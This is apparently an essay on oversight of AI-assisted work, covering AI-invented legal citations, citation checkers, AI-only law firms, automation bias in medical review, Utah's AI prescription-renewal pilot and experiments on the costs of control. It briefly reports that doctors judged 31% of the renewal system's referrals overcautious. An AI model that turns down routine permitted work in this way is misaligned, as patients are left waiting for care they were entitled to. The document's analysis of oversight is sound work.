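In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early versions invented about 25% of their citations and the best version, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. Newer versions also put more citations in each document. Charlotin could still be right about the tools of 2026, which the study did not test. If he is, the recent decline is not evidence that lawyers now check more carefully.

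Lawyers also made many citation errors before they had AI. *A Typology of Typos* (Sobel, Liu and Park, 2026) examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that roughly 6% of citations were defective throughout that period, with no spike after generative AI arrived. Many faulty citations, such as one with a mistyped page number, still lead the reader to the right case, so they do less harm than an invented one. The lack of a spike doesn't mean that citations invented by AI are rare, because Sobel and colleagues could not reliably tell them from human errors, and a few thousand would barely show among millions of filings. But the 6% does show that a lawyer's signature never guaranteed that somebody had checked every citation.

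### Which lawyers, and which firms

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed the American cases in Charlotin's database as of October 2025, and counted 114 that involved lawyers and 160 that involved people representing themselves, who have no licence or professional reputation to lose. Lawyers probably file far more court papers, so their error rate per filing is probably lower. But they also have legal training and better databases, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of responsibility.

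The 114 lawyers' cases involved 129 firms and public offices. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. But most law firms are small, and Pfefferkorn had no figures for how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm produces, so small firms may be no more careless than large ones. If they are, that would count against the view that reputation keeps people careful, because a lawyer who practises alone has her own reputation most directly at stake. Pfefferkorn suggests that such lawyers are short of time and support staff, and many had not understood that AI could invent cases.

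As publicity grew, ignorance became a less plausible excuse. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts criticised one of them in four cases within 30 days. In September 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reported that a foreign lawyer registered in England had defended himself before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal with misleading AI-generated quotations and citations. He had not checked them even though his own career was at stake, and the tribunal ended his right to practise in England.

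The reputation model doesn't account for such cases because it assumes that people weigh the gain from cutting corners against the risk of getting caught. A lawyer who believes the AI system's answer doesn't think she is cutting corners, so a heavier penalty may not change what she does.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell apology

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, had time, staff and written rules. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case concerning Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later the partner in charge, Andrew Dietderich, wrote to the judge to apologise for the motion's fabricated and misquoted authorities, as Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*.

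The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the substance of the letter. The firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished. It trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation independently. The people who prepared the motion did not follow these rules. The firm's separate process for reviewing citations, whether or not AI had produced them, missed the invented ones and other errors that seem to have been at least partly human.

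Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the mistakes and alerted Sullivan & Cromwell. Boies Schiller had itself filed AI-generated errors the year before. A firm can evidently catch another firm's mistakes while missing its own, perhaps because it expects its own work to be right.

An auditor who examined Sullivan & Cromwell's AI policy in March would probably have approved it. The firm had records of who had taken the training, but they could not show whether anyone had looked up the cases in a particular motion. The firm's reputation did not prevent the errors in the motion either, but it may have helped afterwards, since the firm promptly corrected the motion, rechecked its other filings in the case and took responsibility.

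In the English case *Cork v Smith* (2026), the High Court similarly criticised a law firm, a partner and a senior associate publicly over two letters to the court containing false information, according to Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence*. A junior solicitor had used an AI tool that the firm, which Mondaq names as Pinsent Masons, was piloting. By criticising the two senior lawyers, the court made clear that supervisors are responsible for work they did not do themselves.

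### Sanctions or citation checkers

Courts have responded with heavier penalties. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Florida case that ended in an order to pay more than $85,000 in legal fees and a referral for discipline. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Florida now requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a similar proposal in Texas. These rules largely restate what a lawyer's signature already meant. They may still remind a busy lawyer to check, though Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had already had many reminders.

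Judges also consider how lawyers behave after a mistake. Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases in *After the Hallucination* and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline, but that candour, delay and attempts to shift blame often affect how severe the consequences are. That gives lawyers a good reason to admit errors quickly, but does less to make them check before filing. Penalties are also better suited to lawyers than to people without one. New York judges have avoided large fines for people in the second group, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

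Software could find many invented citations before anyone files them. Charlotin has built a checker, so he has both a commercial and an academic interest in the problem. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI models catch citation errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs written before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written descriptions of court decisions, most of them wrong. A GPT-5 agent with access to web search and a free database of court decisions found 84% of the errors overall.

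| Fault in the filing | Share the GPT-5 agent found | Why software may get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist, or its name and reference belong to different cases | More than 80% | Free databases have gaps, so a real case can look invented |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | Free copies of decisions often lack page numbers |
| A quotation differs by a word or two | 95% | The full text may not be available |
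| The case is real but does not support the claim | 83% | Somebody has to interpret the decision |
| The filing leaves out a binding decision against its own side | Not tested | A checker that reads only the citations given will not look for others |
| The filing misstates the facts of the dispute | Not tested | The evidence is not in a legal database |

The agent also raised many false alarms, and only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. For a different agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that figure was 76%, but it found only 63% of the errors. Newer models would probably do better at both, but they still couldn't read decisions they have no access to. Liu and colleagues therefore want free public access to case law, as Canada largely provides. Free access would also help people who can't afford a lawyer or a commercial database.

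False alarms matter more in real filings, where invented cases are rarer than in the test. Suppose that one citation in 1,000 is invented, and that a checker catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 citations, it will flag about 209, of which only nine are invented. A court clerk would then have to look up 209 citations instead of 10,000, and would find nine of the ten fakes. The clerk could not reject a filing just because the software had flagged it.

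Software that checks citations seems a better remedy for nonexistent cases than heavier sanctions. It catches the error before harm is done, and it works equally well whether the lawyer is careless, overworked or mistaken about what AI can do. If courts ran it on every filing, they would also be much more likely to discover fake citations, which would make existing penalties more effective. Once a good checker is cheap, a lawyer who doesn't use one may look as negligent as the tug owners who went to sea without radios.

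Lawyers may mistake a clean result for proof that a brief states the law correctly. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a Delaware court issued a sanctions opinion in November 2026. The lawyer had removed the quotation marks from invented quotations in a brief but left the false legal claims. A program that looked only for missing cases and altered quotations would then have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, a person or program had to read and understand the decisions. Courts still need sanctions for faults like this, and for lawyers who know of a damaging decision and don't disclose it.

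### Garfield.Law

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised the first law firm to deliver its services purely through AI. Garfield.Law helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. A client uploads an unpaid invoice, and the system checks whether the claim is valid, drafts letters and court documents, and guides the client as far as trial. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the firm charged £7.50 at launch for a formal letter demanding payment, and that the regulator spent eight months examining the product, the people and the risks.

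According to the SRA, named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance, like every regulated firm. The system needs the client's approval before taking any step, and it may not propose case law because it might invent some. The regulator therefore relied on this ban, rather than the solicitors' fear of discipline, to prevent invented citations.

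Garfield's founder, the solicitor Philip Young, at first read every document himself and planned to check only samples later. In late 2025, after the court ruling in *Mazur* limited the litigation work that unauthorised people may do, Young said that software is not a person and so cannot "conduct litigation", and that a solicitor still checked each document before it went out. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* also describes a television contest in which Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a £4,500 claim for a builder. The trainee's version took four hours and cost £1,080, while Garfield's took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know which was which, preferred the trainee's version because it contained more information. The builder, who could compare the prices but was less able than the supervisor to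 judge the work, said he would choose the AI.

Garfield later won its first trial, a claim for £7,000 in unpaid fees. It prepared the documents and witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that users had started more than 600 claims and that Garfield had recovered or resolved over £500,000 in just over a year. These figures come from the company and don't include how many claims failed or how often the solicitor had to correct a document. The trial judgment is unpublished, according to the Law Gazette, so outsiders cannot see what the judge thought of Garfield's work.

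In February 2026, the regulator authorised another AI-based firm, LawFairy, which advises on immigration. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, reported in November that the firm had completed its first case for a consumer, helping a Swiss national obtain a British visa. LawFairy applies fixed rules where the law is clear and flags questions of judgement for a person. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, quotes a lawyer who worries that the system may not detect when a case falls under an exception missing from its rules. The lawyer also worries that complaints procedures may not be ready for advice on which no individual lawyer exercised judgement.

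Thomas also reports that Young now rarely sees a solicitor change anything Garfield has written and thinks the human check "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Young may be right, but the low rate of corrections could mean either that the documents are nearly always good or that the solicitor has stopped noticing errors. Garfield could find out which by planting errors in some documents and counting how many the solicitor catches.

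## Whether human review makes AI safer: medicine

Medical researchers have already tested doctors with planted errors, and Garfield could test its solicitor the same way. The results matter outside medicine because organisations using AI depend on human review more often than on any other safeguard.

### How medicine checks doctors and products

In the United States, a doctor must graduate from medical school, pass national examinations and work under supervision before a state board will license her. The board can suspend or revoke her license. Hospitals decide which operations she may perform, colleagues review her patients' deaths and complications, and an injured patient can sue. Courts mostly judge her against what a competent colleague would have done, which they learn from other doctors. None of these checks requires her to show how often her diagnoses are right.

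Drug companies do have to produce such figures. Since 1962, American law has required well-controlled trials showing that a new drug works. One trial compared apixaban, a blood thinner that the man with the irregular heartbeat might take, with an older drug in about 18,000 patients. The trial shows what happens on average to patients like those who took part. His doctor has to judge whether he is similar enough to them, so he depends on both the trial and her judgement.

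AI software for diagnosis usually counts as a medical device, and most devices face a lighter test than drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates both, has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices. Most were authorised because the maker showed that the product was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which often requires no new trial in patients. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software. Congress in effect accepted the doctor's review in place of the regulator's, which makes sense only if doctors catch the software's errors.

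### Doctors with and without language models

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

In one of the experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. In another, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. The bird experts presumably knew enough to tell when the AI system was wrong. Many designers add explanations or confidence scores to help the reviewer, but neither made a significant difference across the experiments.

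Later trials tested doctors who used language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors written cases and let a random half of them use GPT-4 in addition to their usual sources. Graders marked both the doctors' reasoning and their final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had carefully written, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

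The same group got a better result with decisions about treatment and further tests. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a study of 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without and spent about two minutes longer on each case. But they did no better than GPT-4 alone.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) tried to improve how doctors and AI work together by building a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and pointed out any differences. Among 70 doctors, those using only ordinary sources scored 75%. Those who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI system's scored 82%, and those who saw the system's first scored 85%. The system alone scored 90%, but its lead over the doctors who used it could have been due to chance.

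These three trials give good evidence that AI can help doctors, but doctors with AI did not score higher than AI alone in any of them. Developers have since released much stronger models, which makes it even harder for a reviewer to improve on the AI's answers in tasks like these.

However, the tasks favour the AI system, because somebody had already examined the patient, decided which facts mattered and written them down. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient is short of breath or doesn't seem to be taking his tablets, and an AI system that reads only the notes will miss both. The trials therefore show that a doctor adds little when she works from the same notes as the AI system, but not what she adds when only she has seen the patient.

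A clinic can also have the AI system review the doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool at 15 Kenyan clinics that read the clinician's notes during a visit and interrupted only when it found a possible mistake. The study covered 39,849 visits. In the visits that independent doctors rated, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients did not report significantly better outcomes. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study.

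### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who graded breast X-rays by how suspicious they looked. Each X-ray came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

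About 80% of the inexperienced radiologists' grades were right when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% were right when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, though the very experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

Training doctors to use AI may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered checking AI output. Half received correct AI advice on six cases, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. The second group did not know how often the advice would be wrong, but reviewers in real work don't know this either.

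People can also reject good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays. The radiologists' accuracy did not improve on average, although the system was more accurate than most of them. They gave its predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions and their own readings as independent evidence, although both came from the same image.

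### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

The formula for what a check is worth counted only the errors that a reviewer catches, which is the share d. A reviewer can also change an answer that was right. Let r be the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. If the AI system is wrong with probability p, the error rate after her review is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

Her review makes the results more accurate only if she corrects more wrong outputs than she spoils good ones, which means

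p × d > (1 − p) × r

At the clinic, 1% of drafts were wrong (p), and the pharmacist corrected 80% of those (d). Her review then does more good than harm only if she spoils less than 0.81% of the correct drafts (r), or about one in 124. If the system improves until p is 0.1%, that limit falls to about one in 1,250. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore begin to do more harm than good as the system improves.

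The mammography experiment gives rough values for d and r. A radiologist who graded correctly despite a wrong suggestion caught the error, and one who graded wrongly despite a correct suggestion replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

| Radiologists | d | r | Review helps only if the AI is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 43% |
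| Very experienced | 46% | 18% | 28% |

On these figures, a hospital would do better to leave the system's suggestions unchanged, since no hospital would buy a system that was wrong 28% of the time. The figures don't establish this for real screening, because neighbouring grades often lead to the same treatment and 40 images are a small sample. Still, anyone who proposes human review needs some estimate of r, which few organisations measure.

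The inequality also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the pharmacist never changes a dose herself and only holds back drafts that worry her until a doctor has looked. If a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, she could hold back four-fifths of the good drafts before the delays did more harm than the errors she prevented. A reviewer who can only pause a draft is much less dangerous than one who can substitute her own answer, though the clinic would have to pay for the extra doctors.

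### Letting AI decide how much people read

Breast screening offers better evidence, because researchers have tested complete systems of people and AI on real patients. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to maintain this because they have too few experienced readers.

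The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the system had marked, so the trial's results include the effects of any automation bias.

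The trial's first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the full trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI) and had 44% less reading to do.

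Some cancers found by screening would never have made the woman ill, so finding more is not always a benefit. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are a better test because they include those the readers missed. The trial recorded 12% fewer of them with AI. That difference could be chance, but the researchers had designed the trial to show only that AI support was no worse, and it did show that. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all the cancers, up by 6.7 percentage points, without more false alarms.

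MASAI did not measure the AI system alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists contributed. But it shows that an organisation can cut human review by almost half without losing safety, if it directs the remaining review to the riskiest cases. The result also applies to only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one on past Norwegian scans. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers that only one person would read falls from about 13% to under 7%. The hospital would need a study like this one to know that the update was an improvement.

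### What a useful reviewer needs

A reviewer adds most when she has evidence the machine lacks, or at least forms her view before she sees the machine's output. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram separately, and the radiologists did not know the AI system's result. A scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than the usual two. But Everett and colleagues found no clear benefit from having doctors answer first, so the order may matter less when the doctor and the AI system have only the same written case.

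Reviewers also need time. The doctors who improved with GPT-4 on treatment decisions spent more time on each case, and a hospital that buys AI so its doctors can see more patients will be tempted to cut that time. MASAI avoided this conflict by giving radiologists fewer scans to read.

Without feedback, a reviewer can't learn which of her doubts were justified. A doctor who removes a growth from the bowel usually learns from the laboratory within days what it was, but a pharmacist who approves a blood thinner may never hear about the patient's stroke two years later, so years of practice won't necessarily make her better at reviewing.

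Finally, she needs to know where the system fails. An instruction to check everything carefully gives her no reason to look harder at one draft than at another. If she knows that the system often misses herbal remedies, she can ask about them in every case and leave the arithmetic to the machine. A new version may fail elsewhere, so a reviewer who learned the old version's errors could look in the wrong places.

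### Whether the skill survives

During a colonoscopy, AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen for the doctor to check. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* finds consistent evidence from randomised trials that this helps doctors detect more adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It also reports that doctors using AI remove 39% more growths of a mostly harmless type, and that nobody yet knows whether fewer patients die of cancer as a result.

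Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied deskilling among endoscopists by measuring how they performed without AI after they had begun using it. Four Polish clinics introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it for some patients but not others. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

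If AI caused the fall, it reduced the doctors' detection rate by about a fifth within months. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and those examined later may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors' rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, which was also below their earlier rate without it. Since AI normally raises detection, this supports the explanation that the patients differed, and something besides lost skill had probably changed. The study justifies running a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

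Even a modest loss of skill would matter for review, because it lowers d. A hospital that measured its doctors' catch rate when it bought the system could be relying on an outdated figure. It could guard against this loss as airlines do, by making people practise regularly without the automation. Young doctors are a harder problem, because they may never build the skill that older doctors risk losing.

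### Oversight rules and misplaced blame

Many laws require human review but not evidence that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require officials to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, because they follow bad advice and override good advice, and that the requirement lets an agency justify adopting a faulty system by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit both claims for public approval.

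One answer is that review serves purposes other than accuracy. A benefit claimant who can speak to an official can explain something that was not on the form, and someone with authority hears the complaint. Green's second criticism still holds, since an agency can offer appeals without claiming that they make the algorithm safe. Another answer is that the evidence is less bleak than when Green wrote, because MASAI tested a form of oversight that worked. But that is the kind of proof Green asks for, and it supports a carefully designed arrangement, not a bare instruction to keep a human involved. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight goes a little further than such an instruction by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the experiment with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness is not enough.

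Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height had to take over without warning. Much of the public account then focused on the pilots' errors.

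A doctor who approves a hundred AI drafts an hour is in a similar position. She signs the prescriptions, but her employer sets the pace and the developer controls the model.

But blaming the reviewer is sometimes fair. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American crash investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its drivers or to counter the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors had decided not to charge the company. It seems right to hold the driver responsible, but not her alone. If the law excused reviewers altogether, they would have less reason to be careful or to refuse impossible workloads. A fairer rule would hold reviewers responsible for failures they had the time, information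 and authority to prevent, and the designers of the arrangement for the rest.

### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an AI system can work up to renewing prescriptions with no doctor checking first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the state and the company Doctronic signed it in October 2025. For 12 months the system could renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician had already prescribed it. It could not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

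The original list of about 190 drugs includes apixaban, so the man with the irregular heartbeat could ask Doctronic to renew his blood thinner, but not to decide whether he should take one. He would prove his identity and send a photograph of the label, which the system would check against a national prescription network. It would then ask about side effects, other medicines and recent blood tests, and either approve the renewal or pass the case to a doctor. He or his pharmacist could ask for a doctor at any point.

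The agreement reduces human review in stages. In the first stage, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only after it has gone to the pharmacy. In the third, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The first stage originally covered 250 patients. According to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it later tightened this rule, so that each group of medicines needs 250 reviewed prescriptions and the state's consent before it can advance. If doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, and would have noticed any that occurred, they can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 1.2%. That rules out common errors, but a drug that millions of people take needs a much lower rate.

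Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, all from the first stage. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Doctors thought 31% of the system's referrals on clinical grounds were overcautious.

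The rise from 91% to 97% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a second doctor reviewed a case only if the first had doubts. The second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. To check for mistaken approvals as well as mistaken doubts, the company would also need second opinions on a sample of the renewals that the first doctor approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their own auditors. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

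Fortune (2026) reports a more widely publicized figure, that the company's system matched human clinicians 99.2% of the time. According to the agreement, this figure refers to treatment plans in a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of those consultations. Neither figure covers renewals.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, offers a fairer standard by reporting that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state now asks companies in such schemes for this comparison. The comparison shows that the system resembles a typical reviewer, but if doctors approve too many renewals out of habit, a system that does the same will also agree with them often. Testing with planted errors would reveal this shared fault.

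After about three months, the state reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious incidents and that the cases of disagreement carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user trying to trick the system could exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Because a doctor approved every renewal, the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how the system would perform without that review.

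The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the scheme's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the complaint, according to the state's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to preserve doctors' oversight. In May the state responded to one concern, that the system works without the patient's full record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that doctors often renew prescriptions from a queue without the full record either. This is a good argument against holding the system to a standard that doctors often don't meet, but it also implies that human review may be thin.

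The arrangement keeps a doctor's name on every prescription, and the state describes that doctor as accountable. But under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for relying on the system as the named prescriber, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The state's list of later changes to the contract does not mention this clause. The clause shields the doctor from some of the blame that worries Elish, but it also removes some of the protection that patients normally get from medical licensing.

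Patients can still sue under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which leaves their legal remedies intact. The state says companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and Doctronic says it has such a policy. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, who says courts have not worked out whether the company would bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally does, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal rules do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

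Utah has since gone further. In October 2026 it let the company Nolla Health use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system may prescribe only mild treatments for the skin, and only to adults. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. To move past this stage, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and must never have missed a condition that should make it stop. After a serious injury, every case goes back to human review. These terms are stricter than Doctronic's in several ways, which is appropriate because Nolla's system makes the first decision.

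The state's slides to the board list a longer-term option of licensing AI somewhat as the state licenses doctors. FDA evaluation would replace medical school, and a "digital residency" under state supervision would follow. Since a company can replace its model the week after it passes, the state would have to decide which updates require the system to repeat the process.

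## Whether controls strengthen trust or weaken it

Utah's scheme controls the AI system. It also monitors the doctors who check the system, counting how often they agree with it. Controls like these are meant to reassure patients, but critics claim that they make people behave worse and make onlookers trust those people less. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a clinic that timed its pharmacist's approvals might make her care less about her work but still impress its patients. Even if controls raise trust, patients benefit only if the extra trust goes to the systems that deserve it.

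### When a minimum gets less

Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested the first claim with a game in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, starts with 120 points and decides how many to give to the other player, the principal, who receives double that number. Before the agent decides, the principal can demand a minimum or leave the choice free. A selfish agent would give exactly the minimum if the principal demanded one and nothing otherwise, so the principal should always get more by demanding it.

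| Minimum the principal could demand | Average gift when the principal demanded it | Average gift when the principal left the agent free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

When the principal demanded at least 5 points, agents gave half as much as when the principal demanded nothing. A minimum of 20 points barely reduced what the principal received, because it forced selfish agents to give more, which nearly made up for what the others held back. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the demand as a sign of distrust.

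Later work supports the effect but suggests it is less general. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one replication, with a mixed outcome. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) write that the hidden costs appeared again but did not always outweigh the gains from control. They also cite evidence that fewer people hold back effort online than in a laboratory, and that the costs vanish when people see the control as legitimate. How a rule is made also seems to matter. According to *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review of such experiments, rules that one side imposes tend to reduce people's motivation to trust, while rules that people adopt by referendum tend to increase cooperation.

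In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's own experiment, 244 people worked for five rounds, moving sliders to the middle of a line on a screen for a fee per slider. In each round, either a human boss or a program could set a minimum, below which the worker earned nothing. Workers did more when a human boss set a minimum, but a minimum set by the program made little difference. The result for human bosses is less certain because they chose when to set a minimum, whereas the program did so at random. Afterwards, workers could send some of their money to the boss in the hope of getting more back. Those who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, whether the boss or the program had set it. Control can therefore increase how much people do and still damage their trust in the person they work for.

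In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2024) went further and removed controls in an experiment with a German bakery chain of 145 shops. The chain's staff had to record when bread left the oven and whether they had smiled at customers. The chain dropped two unpopular checklists in a random half of its shops. Sales there rose by 2.7%, with no measurable increase in waste or theft and no fall in undercover shoppers' scores. In surveys, staff in those shops reported more trust and commitment. However, unskilled workers became more likely to leave, perhaps because the checklists had given them useful guidance.

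Before the experiment, regional managers predicted which shops would benefit. Sales rose by 5% in those shops and not at all in the rest. The chain then dropped one checklist everywhere but brought back the other, which helped staff coordinate baking.

Friebel and colleagues add a term, θ, for the harm a control does by annoying or insulting people. In the notation of the clinic's sum, a check is worth making when

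d × p × L > c + θ

The clinic's check saved 80 per case and cost 50, so it remains worthwhile unless the resentment it causes costs the clinic more than 30 per case. For example, an irritated pharmacist might stop mentioning problems she wasn't asked to look for. Although θ is hard to measure, the bakery's managers evidently had a good idea where it was large.

Controls may also affect behaviour elsewhere. *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty* compared public transport passengers who had met ticket inspectors with passengers who had not. When given a chance to keep money that wasn't theirs, those who had met inspectors behaved less honestly, including people who had paid their fare.

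### When moderate enforcement does worst

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, asked how the chance of punishment affects contracts between strangers. A first player decides whether to offer a contract. If she refuses, both get $0.50. If she offers it and the second player honours it, both get $1.50. If he breaks it, there is a chance he is caught. If he is caught, she still gets $1.50 and he gets $1.20. If he isn't, she gets $0.20 and he gets $2.50.

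The players' average earnings from a broken contract follow from these payoffs:

| Chance that the law catches a breach | Second player's earnings from breaking the contract (honouring it pays $1.50) | First player's earnings from dealing with a certain cheat (refusing pays $0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
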